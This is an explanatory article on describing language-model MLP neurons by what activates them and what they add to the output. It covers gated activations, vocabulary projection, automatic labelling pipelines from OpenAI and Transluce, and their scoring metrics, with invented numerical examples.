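# Describing language model neurons by what activates them and by what they do to the output

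## What a neuron responds to and what it adds to the output

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Much of its computation runs through small units called neurons, each of which produces one number for every piece of text the model processes. Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model from Alibaba, has 442,368 neurons. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies the inner workings of such networks, would like a short description of each neuron, such as "legal clauses" or "references to the 1980s".

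An input-side description of a neuron gives the text that activates it, and an output-side description gives the effect of that activation on what the model writes. Most existing labels are input-side, because the automatic pipelines that generate them start from recorded activations. People then use these labels to decide which neurons to switch off or turn up, but for that they need to know a neuron's effect on the output, which an input-side label may not help them predict.

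### The residual stream, the MLP layer and the neuron

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it keeps a vector called the residual stream, a list of up to several thousand numbers that each layer updates in turn. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP part (short for "multilayer perceptron", also called a "feed-forward layer"), which works on one token's vector alone. Both parts compute something from the vector and add the result back to it, so the final vector is a sum of many contributions.

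After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by the unembedding, a matrix that holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, its logit, and the model turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Adding 1 to a token's logit multiplies its odds by about 2.7 relative to any token whose logit is unchanged.

A neuron is one hidden unit of an MLP layer. In the older, plain design it computes

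a = σ(w_in · x)

where x is the residual stream vector (after a rescaling step that the formula leaves out) and w_in is the neuron's list of reading weights. The dot product w_in · x is large when x points in roughly the direction of w_in. The function σ is usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, or a smooth relative of it. The result a is the neuron's activation on that token. The neuron then adds a × w_out to the residual stream. Its output vector w_out is fixed once training ends, so the context can only change how much of it the neuron adds. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, accordingly treat a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector".

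Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, gave the best-known interpretation of this arrangement. They call the reading weights a key, which matches a pattern in the text, and the output vector a value, which favours tokens likely to follow that pattern. In their 16-layer model, human annotators looked at the 25 text fragments that most strongly activated each of 160 sampled keys, and found at least one recurring pattern for every key. One value in layer 15 ranked "each" above all other tokens, and "each" was the next word in 68% of its key's top 50 fragments. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) still use the idea in *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, where they write down the weights of a fact-storing MLP directly from a formula, without training.

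### Negative activations

Most recent models use a gated design, in which each neuron has two sets of reading weights:

a = SiLU(w_gate · x) × (w_up · x), with SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

The neuron still adds a × w_out. SiLU(z), also known as Swish, is close to z when z is well above zero and close to zero when z is far below. So when the gate product w_gate · x is clearly positive, the activation has the same sign as w_up · x. If that sign is negative, the neuron adds a negative multiple of w_out, which lowers the logits of tokens it would otherwise raise, and vice versa.

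For inputs a little below zero, SiLU returns a small negative number, never lower than about −0.28. If w_up · x is also negative, the product is positive. These small values can matter. In *Negative pre-activations differentiate syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) studied a small class of neurons that separate similar inputs by mapping them to very different negative values before the activation function, and found that removing these neurons makes the whole model collapse.

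Much of the vocabulary in this field dates from ReLU and doesn't fit gated neurons. In their survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) count a neuron as having fired when its activation is positive. For a gated neuron, this rule ignores everything the neuron does when its activation is negative. The choice of sign is also arbitrary, because flipping the signs of w_up and w_out together doesn't change the neuron's behavior, as Gerstner and Schütze (2025) note in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*. Some researchers now describe each sign separately. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, calls the two sides of a neuron its poles.

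In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, neuron 2760 of layer 28 adds the token "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that the neuron's gate opens only when its activation is negative, so it adds the reverse of its output vector. The automatic label for when this neuron fires doesn't mention John.

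The other is neuron 9634 in the last layer of OLMo-7B. Its output vector points toward "again", while both sets of reading weights point in the opposite direction. The weights alone suggest that the gate and up products should usually share a sign. In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) ran the model on about 20 million tokens and found that 67.7% of the neuron's activations combine a positive gate product with a negative up product. On those tokens the neuron subtracts "again", and the next word is usually an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "instead". They found no pattern in the strongest positive activations, which occur on "door" and the end of "volcanoes". A clearer pattern appears when both products are negative, as they are in 17.34% of activations. The largest of these activations occur where "again" is a plausible next word, for instance after "once", and there the neuron adds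 a little more "again". A tool that listed only the largest positive and negative activations would have missed this pattern.

### An invented neuron with small numbers

Take a residual stream of only three numbers, and a gated neuron in the last layer, so that nothing downstream can alter its effect. Its weights are

- w_gate = (2, 0, 0)
- w_up = (0, 1, 0)
- w_out = (0, 0.2, 0.4)

Suppose the first number in the stream is high when the current token is a year, and the second is positive after "the" and negative after "in". (In real models, single positions in the vector rarely have such neat meanings.) The phrase "the 1998" produces the vector (2, 1, 0), "In 1998" produces (2, −0.5, 0), and "the dog" produces (0, 1, 0).

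The unembedding vectors are (0, 1, 2) for "season", (0, 0, 2) for "election", (0, −1, −1) for the comma and (3, 0, 0) for "1999". The dot product of each vector with w_out gives the change in that token's logit per unit of activation: +1 for "season", +0.8 for "election", −0.6 for the comma and 0 for "1999". Applying the unembedding to an output vector is called vocabulary projection.

| Text so far | w_gate · x | w_up · x | Activation | "season" | "election" | comma | "1999" |
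|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the 1998 | 4 | 1 | 3.93 | +3.93 | +3.14 | −2.36 | 0 |
| In 1998 | 4 | −0.5 | −1.96 | −1.96 | −1.57 | +1.18 | 0 |
| the dog | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After "the 1998" the neuron makes a noun more likely. After "In 1998" the activation has the opposite sign, so the same output vector makes a comma more likely and a noun less likely. Both are sensible continuations. The neuron fires on years in both contexts but never makes a year more likely. A pipeline that labels neurons by their activations would still reasonably call it "years".

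Changing the output vector to (0.5, 0, 0) while keeping the reading weights the same doesn't change any activation in the table, or any label written from those activations. But after "the 1998" the neuron now raises "1999" by 5.9 and has no effect on "season". Because the reading weights and the output vector are separate parameters, no number of recorded activations can distinguish this neuron from the original.

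### Why training relates the two sides anyway

Separate parameters can still end up related, because training adjusts them together. In plain gradient descent, each training token changes the output vector by

−η × a × g

where η is the step size and g is the gradient of the loss (the model's prediction error) with respect to the residual stream at that token. The finished output vector is its random starting value plus the sum of all these changes, with each training context weighted by how strongly the neuron fired there. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) makes the general point that any linear layer trained by gradient descent can be rewritten as a function of its training data.

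In the last layer, ignoring the final rescaling, the negative gradient of the loss with respect to the residual stream, −g, points toward the unembedding vector of the token that came next and away from the average unembedding vector of the tokens the model predicted, weighted by their probabilities. If "season" often comes next where the neuron fires positively, training moves the neuron's output vector toward the unembedding vector of "season". Training also adjusts the reading weights so that the neuron fires more in contexts where adding its output vector would have lowered the loss.

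Training ties a neuron's output vector to what follows the text that activates the neuron, rather than to the text itself. There is therefore no particular reason to expect a neuron that fires on years to promote years. In lower layers, the gradient has passed back through all the layers above, so the output vector accumulates whatever was useful to those layers, which need not resemble any token.

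The measurements are consistent with a real but loose connection between what activates a neuron and what it adds to the output. Geva and colleagues checked whether the top token of each output vector in their model matched the actual next word for the text fragment that activated the neuron most strongly. In layers 1 to 10 it almost never did. From layer 11 the match rate rose to 3.5%, against 0.0004% for a random guess. The test is strict, since it uses a single token and a single fragment, and it assumes that every layer works in the same space as the unembedding, which Geva and colleagues call naïve. The 3.5% rate is thousands of times higher than chance, but far too low to infer what a neuron adds from what activates it, or the reverse.

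Gerstner and Schütze measured the cosine between a neuron's reading weights and its output vector. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, −1 for opposite ones and close to 0 for a random pair with thousands of entries. In Llama-3.2-3B, about a quarter of all neurons have an output vector whose cosine with at least one set of reading weights is above 0.5 or below −0.5, and in layers 7 to 11 the share reaches half. In all 12 models they examined, the median cosine between w_up and w_out is positive in the early-middle layers and negative in the final ones, so earlier neurons tend to add more of what they detect and late ones tend to remove it. If a late neuron detects a prediction of "again" and removes it, the label "again" would be the opposite of its effect on the output. This evidence comes from weights alone, and Gerstner and Schütze left the ablation experiments that would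 confirm the neurons' roles for later.

### What a label such as "years" might mean

A reader who sees the label "years" on a neuron could take it as any of these claims:

- The neuron fires on years.
- The neuron carries the year for later computation.
- The neuron pushes the output toward years.

To check whether a neuron fires on years, it is enough to run the model on text with and without years and record the neuron's positive and negative activations. Whether it pushes the output toward years depends on its output vector and how later layers process it, so testing this requires changing the activation and observing the output. The invented neuron fires on years but does not push the output toward them.

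The claim people most often make without noticing is that a neuron carries the year. A neuron carries the year only if its activation differs between 1998 and 1975 and something later in the model depends on that difference. The invented neuron doesn't meet this requirement, because its activation is 3.93 after "the 1998" and would also be 3.93 after "the 1975". It does carry whether a noun is about to follow the year. For a real neuron, the direct test is an interchange intervention, in which researchers give the neuron the activation it has on a text about 1975 while the model processes a text about 1998, then check whether the output changes as predicted.

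Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, distinguished information that a network encodes from information that it uses. Information is encoded if an outside classifier, called a probe, can recover it from the activations. It is used if changing it changes the model's predictions in the corresponding way. They studied the 768 dimensions of word representations in M-BERT, a multilingual model, rather than MLP neurons. They ranked these dimensions by importance for grammatical properties such as tense and gender, using two methods based on probes and a simpler one that compares averages between, for example, past-tense and present-tense words. They found that encoded and used information overlapped only partly. When a probe had to recover a property from a few top-ranked dimensions, one of the probe-based rankings did best and the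 simple ranking usually did worse. When they instead altered the top-ranked dimensions and observed the model's predictions, the simple ranking was mostly the best, and the ranking that had done best in the probe test was mostly the worst.

### Steering, ablation and SAE features

Steering means setting a neuron's activation to a chosen value, or adding a multiple of its output vector, while the model generates text. The *Neuron Persona Library* did this to every neuron of Qwen3-8B, once upward and once downward, and asked the model "Who are you?" each time. With neuron 271 of layer 7 pushed up, the model answered that it was a smallpox virus. The formula was

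h ← h + c × w_out, with c = ±α × r / ‖w_out‖

where h is the residual stream after the neuron's layer, r is the typical length of that vector on the prompt, ‖w_out‖ is the length of the output vector, and α starts at 1.25. The added vector was at first longer than the residual stream itself. A push of that size shows what the output vector *can* do to the model. It says much less about what the neuron does at its ordinary activations, which may be far smaller.

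In ablation, the experimenter replaces a neuron's activation with zero, or with its average, and measures how much worse the model performs. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) zeroed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert layers of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on every pass, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. This suggests that strong activations, both positive and negative, account for most of the neurons' effect on the output. The share of neurons that must be kept seems to depend a lot on the model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed 23 models the same 2.9% rise in loss. The largest Gemma 3 model had to keep 21.5% of its neurons on each token, and the smallest had to keep 37.9%.

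A small loss after ablation doesn't prove that a unit has no influence, because other units may hold the same information. For example, Antverg and Belinkov zeroed 50 dimensions in M-BERT that they had picked for Spanish gender. The error rate was 1%, and none of the errors were changes of gender. When they instead pushed the same dimensions toward the opposite gender, the error rate was 49%, and in 37% of all predictions the model produced the right word with the wrong gender.

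Much of the evidence about descriptions comes from SAE features rather than neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second model, trained to reconstruct a vector of the language model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Each direction is a feature. The SAE's encoder computes how active the feature is, and its decoder contains the vector that the feature adds to the sum. Like a neuron, an SAE feature therefore has an input side and an output side, and researchers can test it in the same ways. They can record the texts that activate it, project its vector onto the vocabulary, or clamp its activation to a high value and see what the model writes. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) defines "feature" broadly enough to cover both neurons and SAE features. Its opening example is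 a feature that activates on sentences about business competition and promotes the concept of war. Both facts are needed to interpret it as a feature for trade wars and bidding wars.

We can therefore expect a gap between input-side and output-side descriptions for both neurons and SAE features, but its size may differ because the two units work differently. SAEs that use ReLU produce no negative activations, so their features lack the sign problem that gated neurons have. An SAE also learns to reconstruct a vector. If it is trained on the residual stream, a feature's direction represents something already present there, perhaps put there by hundreds of neurons, whereas a neuron's output vector is something new that the neuron adds. Ablating the feature removes the whole direction, while ablating one neuron removes only that neuron's contribution to it. Steering results are likely to differ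 for similar reasons. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) suggests that the two units may differ less in readability than people once assumed, but a percentage measured on SAE features is not an estimate for neurons until someone repeats the measurement on neurons.

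## Descriptions written from recorded activations

Most labels for language model neurons now come from some version of a pipeline that OpenAI released in May 2023. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons each. GPT-4 wrote each label from a few text passages and the neuron's activation on every token in them.

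### The OpenAI pipeline, step by step

In this pipeline, the subject model contains the neurons, the explainer model writes the descriptions, and the simulator model tests them. GPT-4 was both the explainer and the simulator.

1. Run the subject model on a corpus and record how strongly each neuron fires on each token. The corpus held 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens, according to Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*.
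2. For each neuron, pick the five excerpts that contain its highest single-token activations.
3. Rescale the activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10, and show the explainer the excerpts as a list of tokens, each with its number. The explainer writes a short description.
4. Give the simulator the description and some other excerpts, without their activations. For every token, the simulator predicts a number from 0 to 10.
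5. Compute the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. This is the simulation score.

In step 4, the prediction is an average of the numbers 0 to 10, weighted by the probability the simulator gives each one. If the simulator puts 70% on "0" and 30% on "10", the prediction is 3. The correlation in step 5 is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for unrelated numbers. It depends only on the pattern of the predictions, so doubling all of them would not change the score.

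The choice of excerpts in step 4 matters a great deal. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes one version with five random excerpts and another, called top-and-random, with five top-activating excerpts and five random ones. Purely random text would be the fairer test, but most neurons fire strongly so rarely that a few hundred random tokens may not include any strong activations. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), which applied almost the same protocol to SAE features, used the top-and-random version for this reason.

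The scores were low, with an average of 0.151, as quoted in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024). OpenAI reported in its announcement of the paper, also titled *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, that just over 1,000 neurons had descriptions scoring at least 0.8. That is about 0.3% of the total, and OpenAI found most of these neurons not very interesting. Scores were lower in later layers and in larger subject models.

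Part of the problem may lie in the neurons themselves. Bills and colleagues also searched for directions in activation space that would be easy to describe, repeatedly adjusting each direction to raise its simulation score. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) reports that these directions averaged 0.718 in layer 10, where ordinary neurons averaged 0.147. The comparison favors the directions because they were optimized for the score used to judge them, but the gap still makes it hard to attribute the neurons' low scores to GPT-4's explanations alone.

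The prompt format also affected the scores, at least for weaker explainers. Lee and colleagues replaced the long list of token-activation pairs with the plain text followed by a list of the most active tokens, which cut the average prompt from 2,338 tokens to 959. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, the average score on random neurons rose from 0.096 to 0.125. With GPT-4, it hardly changed (0.121 against 0.124).

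### What a simulation score rewards

A top-and-random score can be high because the simulator predicts which tokens within a passage make the neuron fire, or only because it distinguishes the top-activating passages from the random ones. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, measured how high a score the second ability can produce alone, using OpenAI's released data for 400 GPT-2 XL neurons. The files list each neuron's top-activating excerpts first. A rule that predicts activity on every token of the first five excerpts, and none on the rest, scores 0.227 without using a description. GPT-4's simulator, which was given the description, scored 0.160 on the same data.

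GPT-4 didn't know the order of the excerpts, so this doesn't prove that its descriptions were empty. But a label that gets the general topic right and is wrong about which words matter could score about 0.2 on such a set.

A label can also be too broad and still score well. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) illustrates this with an invented image neuron that fires only on pets. The label "animal" has perfect recall, because every picture that activates the neuron shows an animal, but poor precision, because many animals don't activate it. "Dog" has the opposite problem, because it misses the other pets. A test made up mainly of top-activating examples checks recall but does little to check precision. The random excerpts are meant to catch overly broad labels, but five random passages will seldom contain near misses, such as a wolf or a cow, that would separate "animal" from "pet". Bills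 and colleagues raised scores by having GPT-4 think up possible counterexamples and revise the description based on the subject model's activations on them.

### The ablation score

Correlation treats all of a neuron's activations alike, whether or not they affect what the model predicts. Bills and colleagues therefore proposed a second measure, which puts the simulated activations back into the subject model. Atkinson and Feucht give it as

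ablation score = 1 − E[JSD(m(x, n = s(x)), m(x))] / E[JSD(m(x, n = μ), m(x))]

Here m(x) is the model's normal next-token distribution at each position of text x. m(x, n = s(x)) is the distribution after neuron n's activations are replaced with the simulated ones, and m(x, n = μ) is the distribution after they are replaced with the neuron's mean activation over all tokens. JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. It is 0 if they are identical and at most 0.69 (in natural logarithms). E is the average over texts and positions.

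The denominator is the damage from replacing the neuron's activations with their mean. The numerator is the damage from replacing them with activations predicted from the description. A score of 1 means the model behaves exactly as usual, 0 means the description is no better than the mean, and a negative score means it is worse.

An invented neuron fires at 4 on years and at 0 elsewhere. It is tested on four positions, two of them years, so its mean activation is 2. Each unit of activation adds 1 to the logit of "season". After "the 1998", the model gives "season" a probability of 5% without the neuron, 27% with the neuron at its mean, and 73% with it at 4. At the other three positions, "season" is practically impossible whatever the neuron's activation. There are two candidate labels, A ("years before a noun") and B ("years in brackets"), and each is right about one of the two years. The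 example assumes that the simulator's predictions are already on the neuron's own scale.

| Position | Real activation | Predicted from A | Predicted from B | JSD, mean | JSD, A | JSD, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the 1998 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0.111 | 0 | 0.282 |
| (1998 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| dog | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| of | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.028 | 0 | 0.070 |

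Both labels have a correlation of 0.58 with the real activations, but label A has an ablation score of 1 − 0 / 0.028 = 1, and label B has a score of 1 − 0.070 / 0.028, or about −1.5. A scores higher because its errors occur only where they don't affect the model's output, while B sets the neuron's activation to zero at the one position where the output depends on it.

So the ablation score tests whether a description predicts the neuron's firing where the firing affects the output. It doesn't test whether the description identifies that effect, even though computing the score involves intervening on the model and measuring its output. Neither label mentions "season", and the omission doesn't lower either label's score. If the neuron raised "election" instead, by the same amount and from the same starting probability, every number in the table and both scores would be the same. A simulator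 that predicts the activations perfectly gets 1 for any output vector, because putting the correct activations back changes nothing.

Ablation scoring also takes a lot of compute, because it requires rerunning the subject model with altered activations. Bills and colleagues mostly relied on correlation, after finding that it tracked the ablation score reasonably well. Both scores are input-side, so their agreement across neurons doesn't show that a label describes what a neuron does to the output. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) used interventions on the model to show that a label with a high simulation score can miss what the neuron causes.

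In its announcement, OpenAI acknowledged this gap with the example of a neuron that activates on periods. The neuron could be signaling to later layers that the next word needs a capital letter, or adding one to a count of sentences. The label "periods" would be correct in both cases.

### Transluce's labels for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct

In October 2024, Choi and colleagues at the research lab Transluce scaled the method up to a more modern model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They labelled all 458,752 of its MLP neurons and released the labels as a database. They kept the basic loop of explaining and simulating but changed how almost every part of it was done.

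Their corpus combined a million chat conversations with a large sample of web text to cover both kinds of input the model had seen. Because Llama's neurons are gated, they collected two sets of top examples (exemplars) per neuron, one for positive activations and one for negative, and described each set separately. One neuron activates most positively on the word "East" or "east", as in "east coast", and most negatively on places in the Pacific Northwest, such as Puget Sound.

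The explainer received 10 to 20 exemplars at a time, with the strongly activating tokens marked, and wrote several candidate descriptions from varied prompts. A simulator then scored each candidate on 25 held-out passages (20 top-activating and five random), and the highest-scoring one became the label. Candidates for the same neuron can get very different scores. For neuron 8883 in the last layer, the exemplars contained words such as "OBTAIN" and "Fedora Extras Quality Assurance", along with passages in Russian and Italian. One candidate, "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation", could seem plausible on a quick read of the exemplars but scored 0.01. Another, which listed word fragments like "ab", "stab" and "LAB", scored 0.86.

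To do this for every neuron, Choi and colleagues needed cheaper models. They finetuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as a simulator that outputs its predictions directly. For the explainer, they had GPT-4o-mini write 50 candidate descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons, then finetuned it on the best ones. The released database contains the best of 25 descriptions that this finetuned model wrote for each neuron. They then finetuned an explainer with only 8 billion parameters on the database's descriptions of 8,000 neurons, and it scored slightly higher than the finetuned GPT-4o-mini. The database cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron.

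For comparison, a human expert, one of the paper's authors, wrote descriptions for 100 random neurons. The automatic descriptions averaged 0.61 and the human ones 0.55, and the automatic description scored higher for 75 of the 100 neurons. The comparison somewhat favored the pipeline, which picked the best of 25 attempts per neuron, while the human made about three. The simulator had also learned from descriptions in the pipeline's style, so Choi and colleagues repeated the comparison with an ordinary Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as simulator. The automatic descriptions still scored higher, but the averages dropped to 0.38 and 0.34.

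The same descriptions of the same neurons thus scored 0.61 or 0.38 depending on the simulator. The subject model and the corpus also changed between the 0.151 reported in 2023 and the 0.61, so the higher score doesn't show that neurons have become four times easier to explain. The comparison with the human supports a narrower conclusion, that an inexpensive pipeline describes neurons about as well as an expert does when both are given the same exemplars.

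Better explainers and more candidates won't make these descriptions capture a neuron's effect on the output, because candidates are selected for how well they help the simulator predict activations. If one of the 25 candidates included what the neuron promotes, that information would help the simulator only if it also helped predict the activations. Choi and colleagues list this among their limitations, noting that the pipeline describes what information a neuron represents and not how later computation uses it. Some explainers do get limited information about output effects. EleutherAI, a non-profit research lab, experimented with a prompt in which the explainer lists the tokens a unit boosts before it writes the explanation.

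### Labels that change with the corpus

A neuron's label can depend on which corpus its top-activating passages come from. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) gave the standard demonstration in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. BERT is an older model that turns a sentence into a vector, and their "neurons" were single coordinates of the final-layer vector for the whole sentence, not MLP neurons. They looked up the sentences that most activated coordinate 221 in several datasets.

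In questions from Quora, the top-activating sentences all asked about the meaning of a song. In Wikipedia passages, they opened with a date, such as "On 15 September 1940". In novels, they described people pulling things out of pockets and briefcases. Someone with only one of these datasets would have written a confident label. The annotated coordinates averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each across four datasets.

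Two annotators agreed that there was a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for real coordinates. In the control conditions, the figure was 82% for random directions in the same space and 14% for sentences drawn at random. BERT places similar sentences near one another, so the sentences at the far end of almost any direction tend to resemble each other. A clear pattern in a unit's top examples is therefore weak evidence that the unit itself has a particular meaning in the model.

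This evidence came from one small model with whole-sentence vectors. MLP neurons in a text generator fire on particular tokens and may well be steadier, but recent work on SAE features suggests the problem persists. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied one element of the pipeline at a time on features of Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. When they drew a new sample of activating examples from the same corpus, the ten features with the best simulation scores overlapped with the previous ten about as much as chance would predict. Average scores remained stable, so a paper that reports only averages wouldn't reveal this. The instability came from the examples, and rewording the explanations made little difference to simulation scores.

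### Weaker activations, rarer uses and silence

Five excerpts out of 60,000 is one in 12,000, a far smaller share than the 7.8% of activations that Tigges and colleagues kept in their ablation experiment. A neuron may do something different in the range between the two. Choi and colleagues found that some neurons that mattered for a behavior under study had activations well below those in the neurons' exemplars, so the labels might not apply.

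*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) writes several descriptions per neuron. The method takes 1,000 excerpts spread across the top 1% of a neuron's average activations, groups them into five clusters by textual similarity, and has Gemini 1.5 Pro label each cluster separately. OpenAI's work had marked neuron 3815 in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL as possibly having a single meaning. PRISM gave it separate labels, including ones for quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles.

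To test a label, the researchers generated new texts to match it and measured how often the neuron responded more to these than to control texts (50% would be chance). For GPT-2 XL neurons, the best of PRISM's five labels reached 85%, against 64% for OpenAI's single label. Much of this lead comes from having five attempts. The average PRISM label reached only 65%, as did the best of five labels taken at random from other neurons. The gap between this random baseline and 85% is good evidence that many neurons have a use that a single label misses. The evidence is weaker for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the best label reached 71% and the average one 52%. PRISM also considers only positive activations, and it still starts from the top 1%.

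Units that don't activate on the corpus are a different problem. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) sets out a protocol for SAE features that gives no label to a feature whose activation varies in fewer than 20 of 50,000 text fragments. Gur-Arieh and colleagues later described some such features from their outputs. An MLP neuron's activation is rarely exactly zero, so the neuron always has some top five passages, and the explainer will write a label for them even if the corpus lacks the text the neuron really responds to. Unlike a missing label, this label gives the user no sign of the gap.

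### What activation-based labels are good for

These descriptions are well suited to detection. Someone who wants to know whether a model is processing legal text, or which neurons respond to a particular topic, needs to know when a neuron fires rather than how it affects the output. The descriptions carry this information on ordinary text as well as on hand-picked passages. Chen tested 49 SAE features of GPT-2 small on natural text cut at random points, with an open 8-billion-parameter model as simulator. The score was 0.194 with the right descriptions and 0.019 with the descriptions shuffled among features. Van der Ben and colleagues compared four measures and found that detection scoring, in which a model judges only whether a passage activates a feature, was the most stable, although it too varied with the corpus.

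Knowing when a neuron fires also helps someone who wants to change the model. Switching a neuron off has no effect where its activation is already zero. If the label "legal clauses" is accurate, switching off that neuron should barely change the model's output on a recipe. The label therefore provides part of what a user needs to predict side effects, namely which texts the change will affect. The output vector alone doesn't show this.

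The labels also make a model's neurons searchable. Transluce built an interface that lists the neurons active on a given input and groups them by their descriptions, and Choi and colleagues used it to investigate known failures of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For example, they found "bible" neurons that were active on inputs with no biblical content, which would have been hard to notice among half a million unlabelled neurons. To learn whether those neurons contributed to a wrong answer, a user has to change the neurons' activations and run the model again. The same interface allows this.

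## Reading a neuron's effect from its weights

Because a neuron's output vector is fixed, anyone who has the model's weights can work out what the neuron adds without running any text through the model. The standard tool is vocabulary projection, which many papers call the logit lens:

logits = W_U · norm(w_out)

W_U is the unembedding, and norm is the normalization that the model applies to the residual stream just before unembedding. The result is a score for every token in the vocabulary, from the tokens that a positive activation raises most to those it lowers most.

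In a running model, the normalization divides by the size of the whole residual stream, which varies with the text. The scores for a lone output vector are therefore relative. They rank the tokens but don't show how many logits each one gains in a real sentence. Many people leave the normalization out. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) did so in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* and confirmed that their findings also hold with it.

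### From a token list to a description

The forum post *Exploring vocabulary alignment of neurons in Llama-3.2-1B* lists the five strongest tokens for each of the first 20 neurons of layer 13, near the end of the model. For neuron 6 they are "coming" (0.312), "Coming" (0.268), "Coming" (0.246), "coming" (0.228) and "Up" (0.224). The repeated words are separate tokens, with and without a leading space.

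A description can start from what the tokens share, which here is one word in four forms, and then account for any token that differs. The exception is "up", which fits because "coming up" is a common phrase. A fair description would be "changes the score of 'coming', perhaps as part of 'coming up'". The word "changes" is needed because the post ranks tokens by absolute value, so the list doesn't show whether the output vector points toward "coming" or away from it. In a gated model like this one, even a signed list wouldn't show whether the neuron usually raises or lowers the score, because the activation can take either sign and you have to run text through the model to see which it usually has.

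Most of the 20 neurons are harder to describe. Fifteen have top scores of 0.107 or less, and their lists are mostly fragments. Neuron 0, for example, has "hazi", "unders", "Lak", "OK" and "igrants", with a top score of 0.080. Neuron 13 is an exception, with "disconnected", "connection" and "connect", though all three score under 0.09. The other five neurons have top scores above 0.15 and readable lists, four of which are about "St", "det", "for" and plural endings.

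Even a random vector has five top tokens, and people are good at finding patterns in short lists. To measure how much this matters, Geva and colleagues took 10 output vectors per layer from GPT-2 and from WikiLM, a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia, and gave graduate students the top 30 tokens of each. The students looked for any pattern shared by at least four tokens. In GPT-2, they matched 37% of the tokens to a concept, compared with 16% for random vectors with similar statistics. In WikiLM, the figures were 55.1% and 22.7%. One clear example was a GPT-2 vector whose top tokens included "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda" and "burgers".

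So the lists are informative, but a reader who finds a pattern in a few tokens should remember the 16%. Geva and colleagues think their figures underestimate the true share, because patterns are hard to identify without context. Each vector took 8.5 minutes on average to examine, and some patterns, such as villages in Europe near rivers, require outside knowledge. They also used the concepts to control GPT-2, and increasing the weight of 10 chosen output vectors reduced the toxicity of its text by almost half.

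### Sorting neurons by the shape of the projection

Reading lists by hand doesn't scale to hundreds of thousands of neurons. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, instead sorted neurons by the overall shape of their projections, using three statistics. Write z for the scores of all tokens, μ for their mean and σ for their standard deviation. Then

- variance = σ²
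- skew = average of ((z − μ)/σ)³
- kurtosis = average of ((z − μ)/σ)⁴ − 3

Kurtosis is high when a few tokens have extreme scores and the rest have almost none. (Subtracting 3 makes it zero for a bell curve.) Skew gives the side on which the extreme tokens lie. An invented vocabulary of 1,000 tokens shows how the statistics separate the types:

| Neuron's effect on the logits | Variance | Skew | Kurtosis | Type |
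|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 for 10 tokens, 0 for the rest | 0.0099 | 9.8 | 95 | prediction |
| −1 for 10 tokens, 0 for the rest | 0.0099 | −9.8 | 95 | suppression |
| +1 for 500 tokens, −1 for the other 500 | 1 | 0 | −2 | partition |
| +1 for every token | 0 | undefined | undefined | no direct effect |

The last neuron has no direct effect because raising every logit equally leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

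In GPT-2 medium, Gurnee and colleagues found a prediction neuron that increases the probability of whole numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are mostly years, and a suppression neuron that decreases the probability of tokens containing an open parenthesis. One partition neuron makes tokens that begin with a space more likely and all others less likely. Prediction neurons become more common from about the middle of the model until the last layers, where suppression neurons abruptly become much more numerous. The pattern held in five copies of the model trained from different random starting points, and in five Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters.

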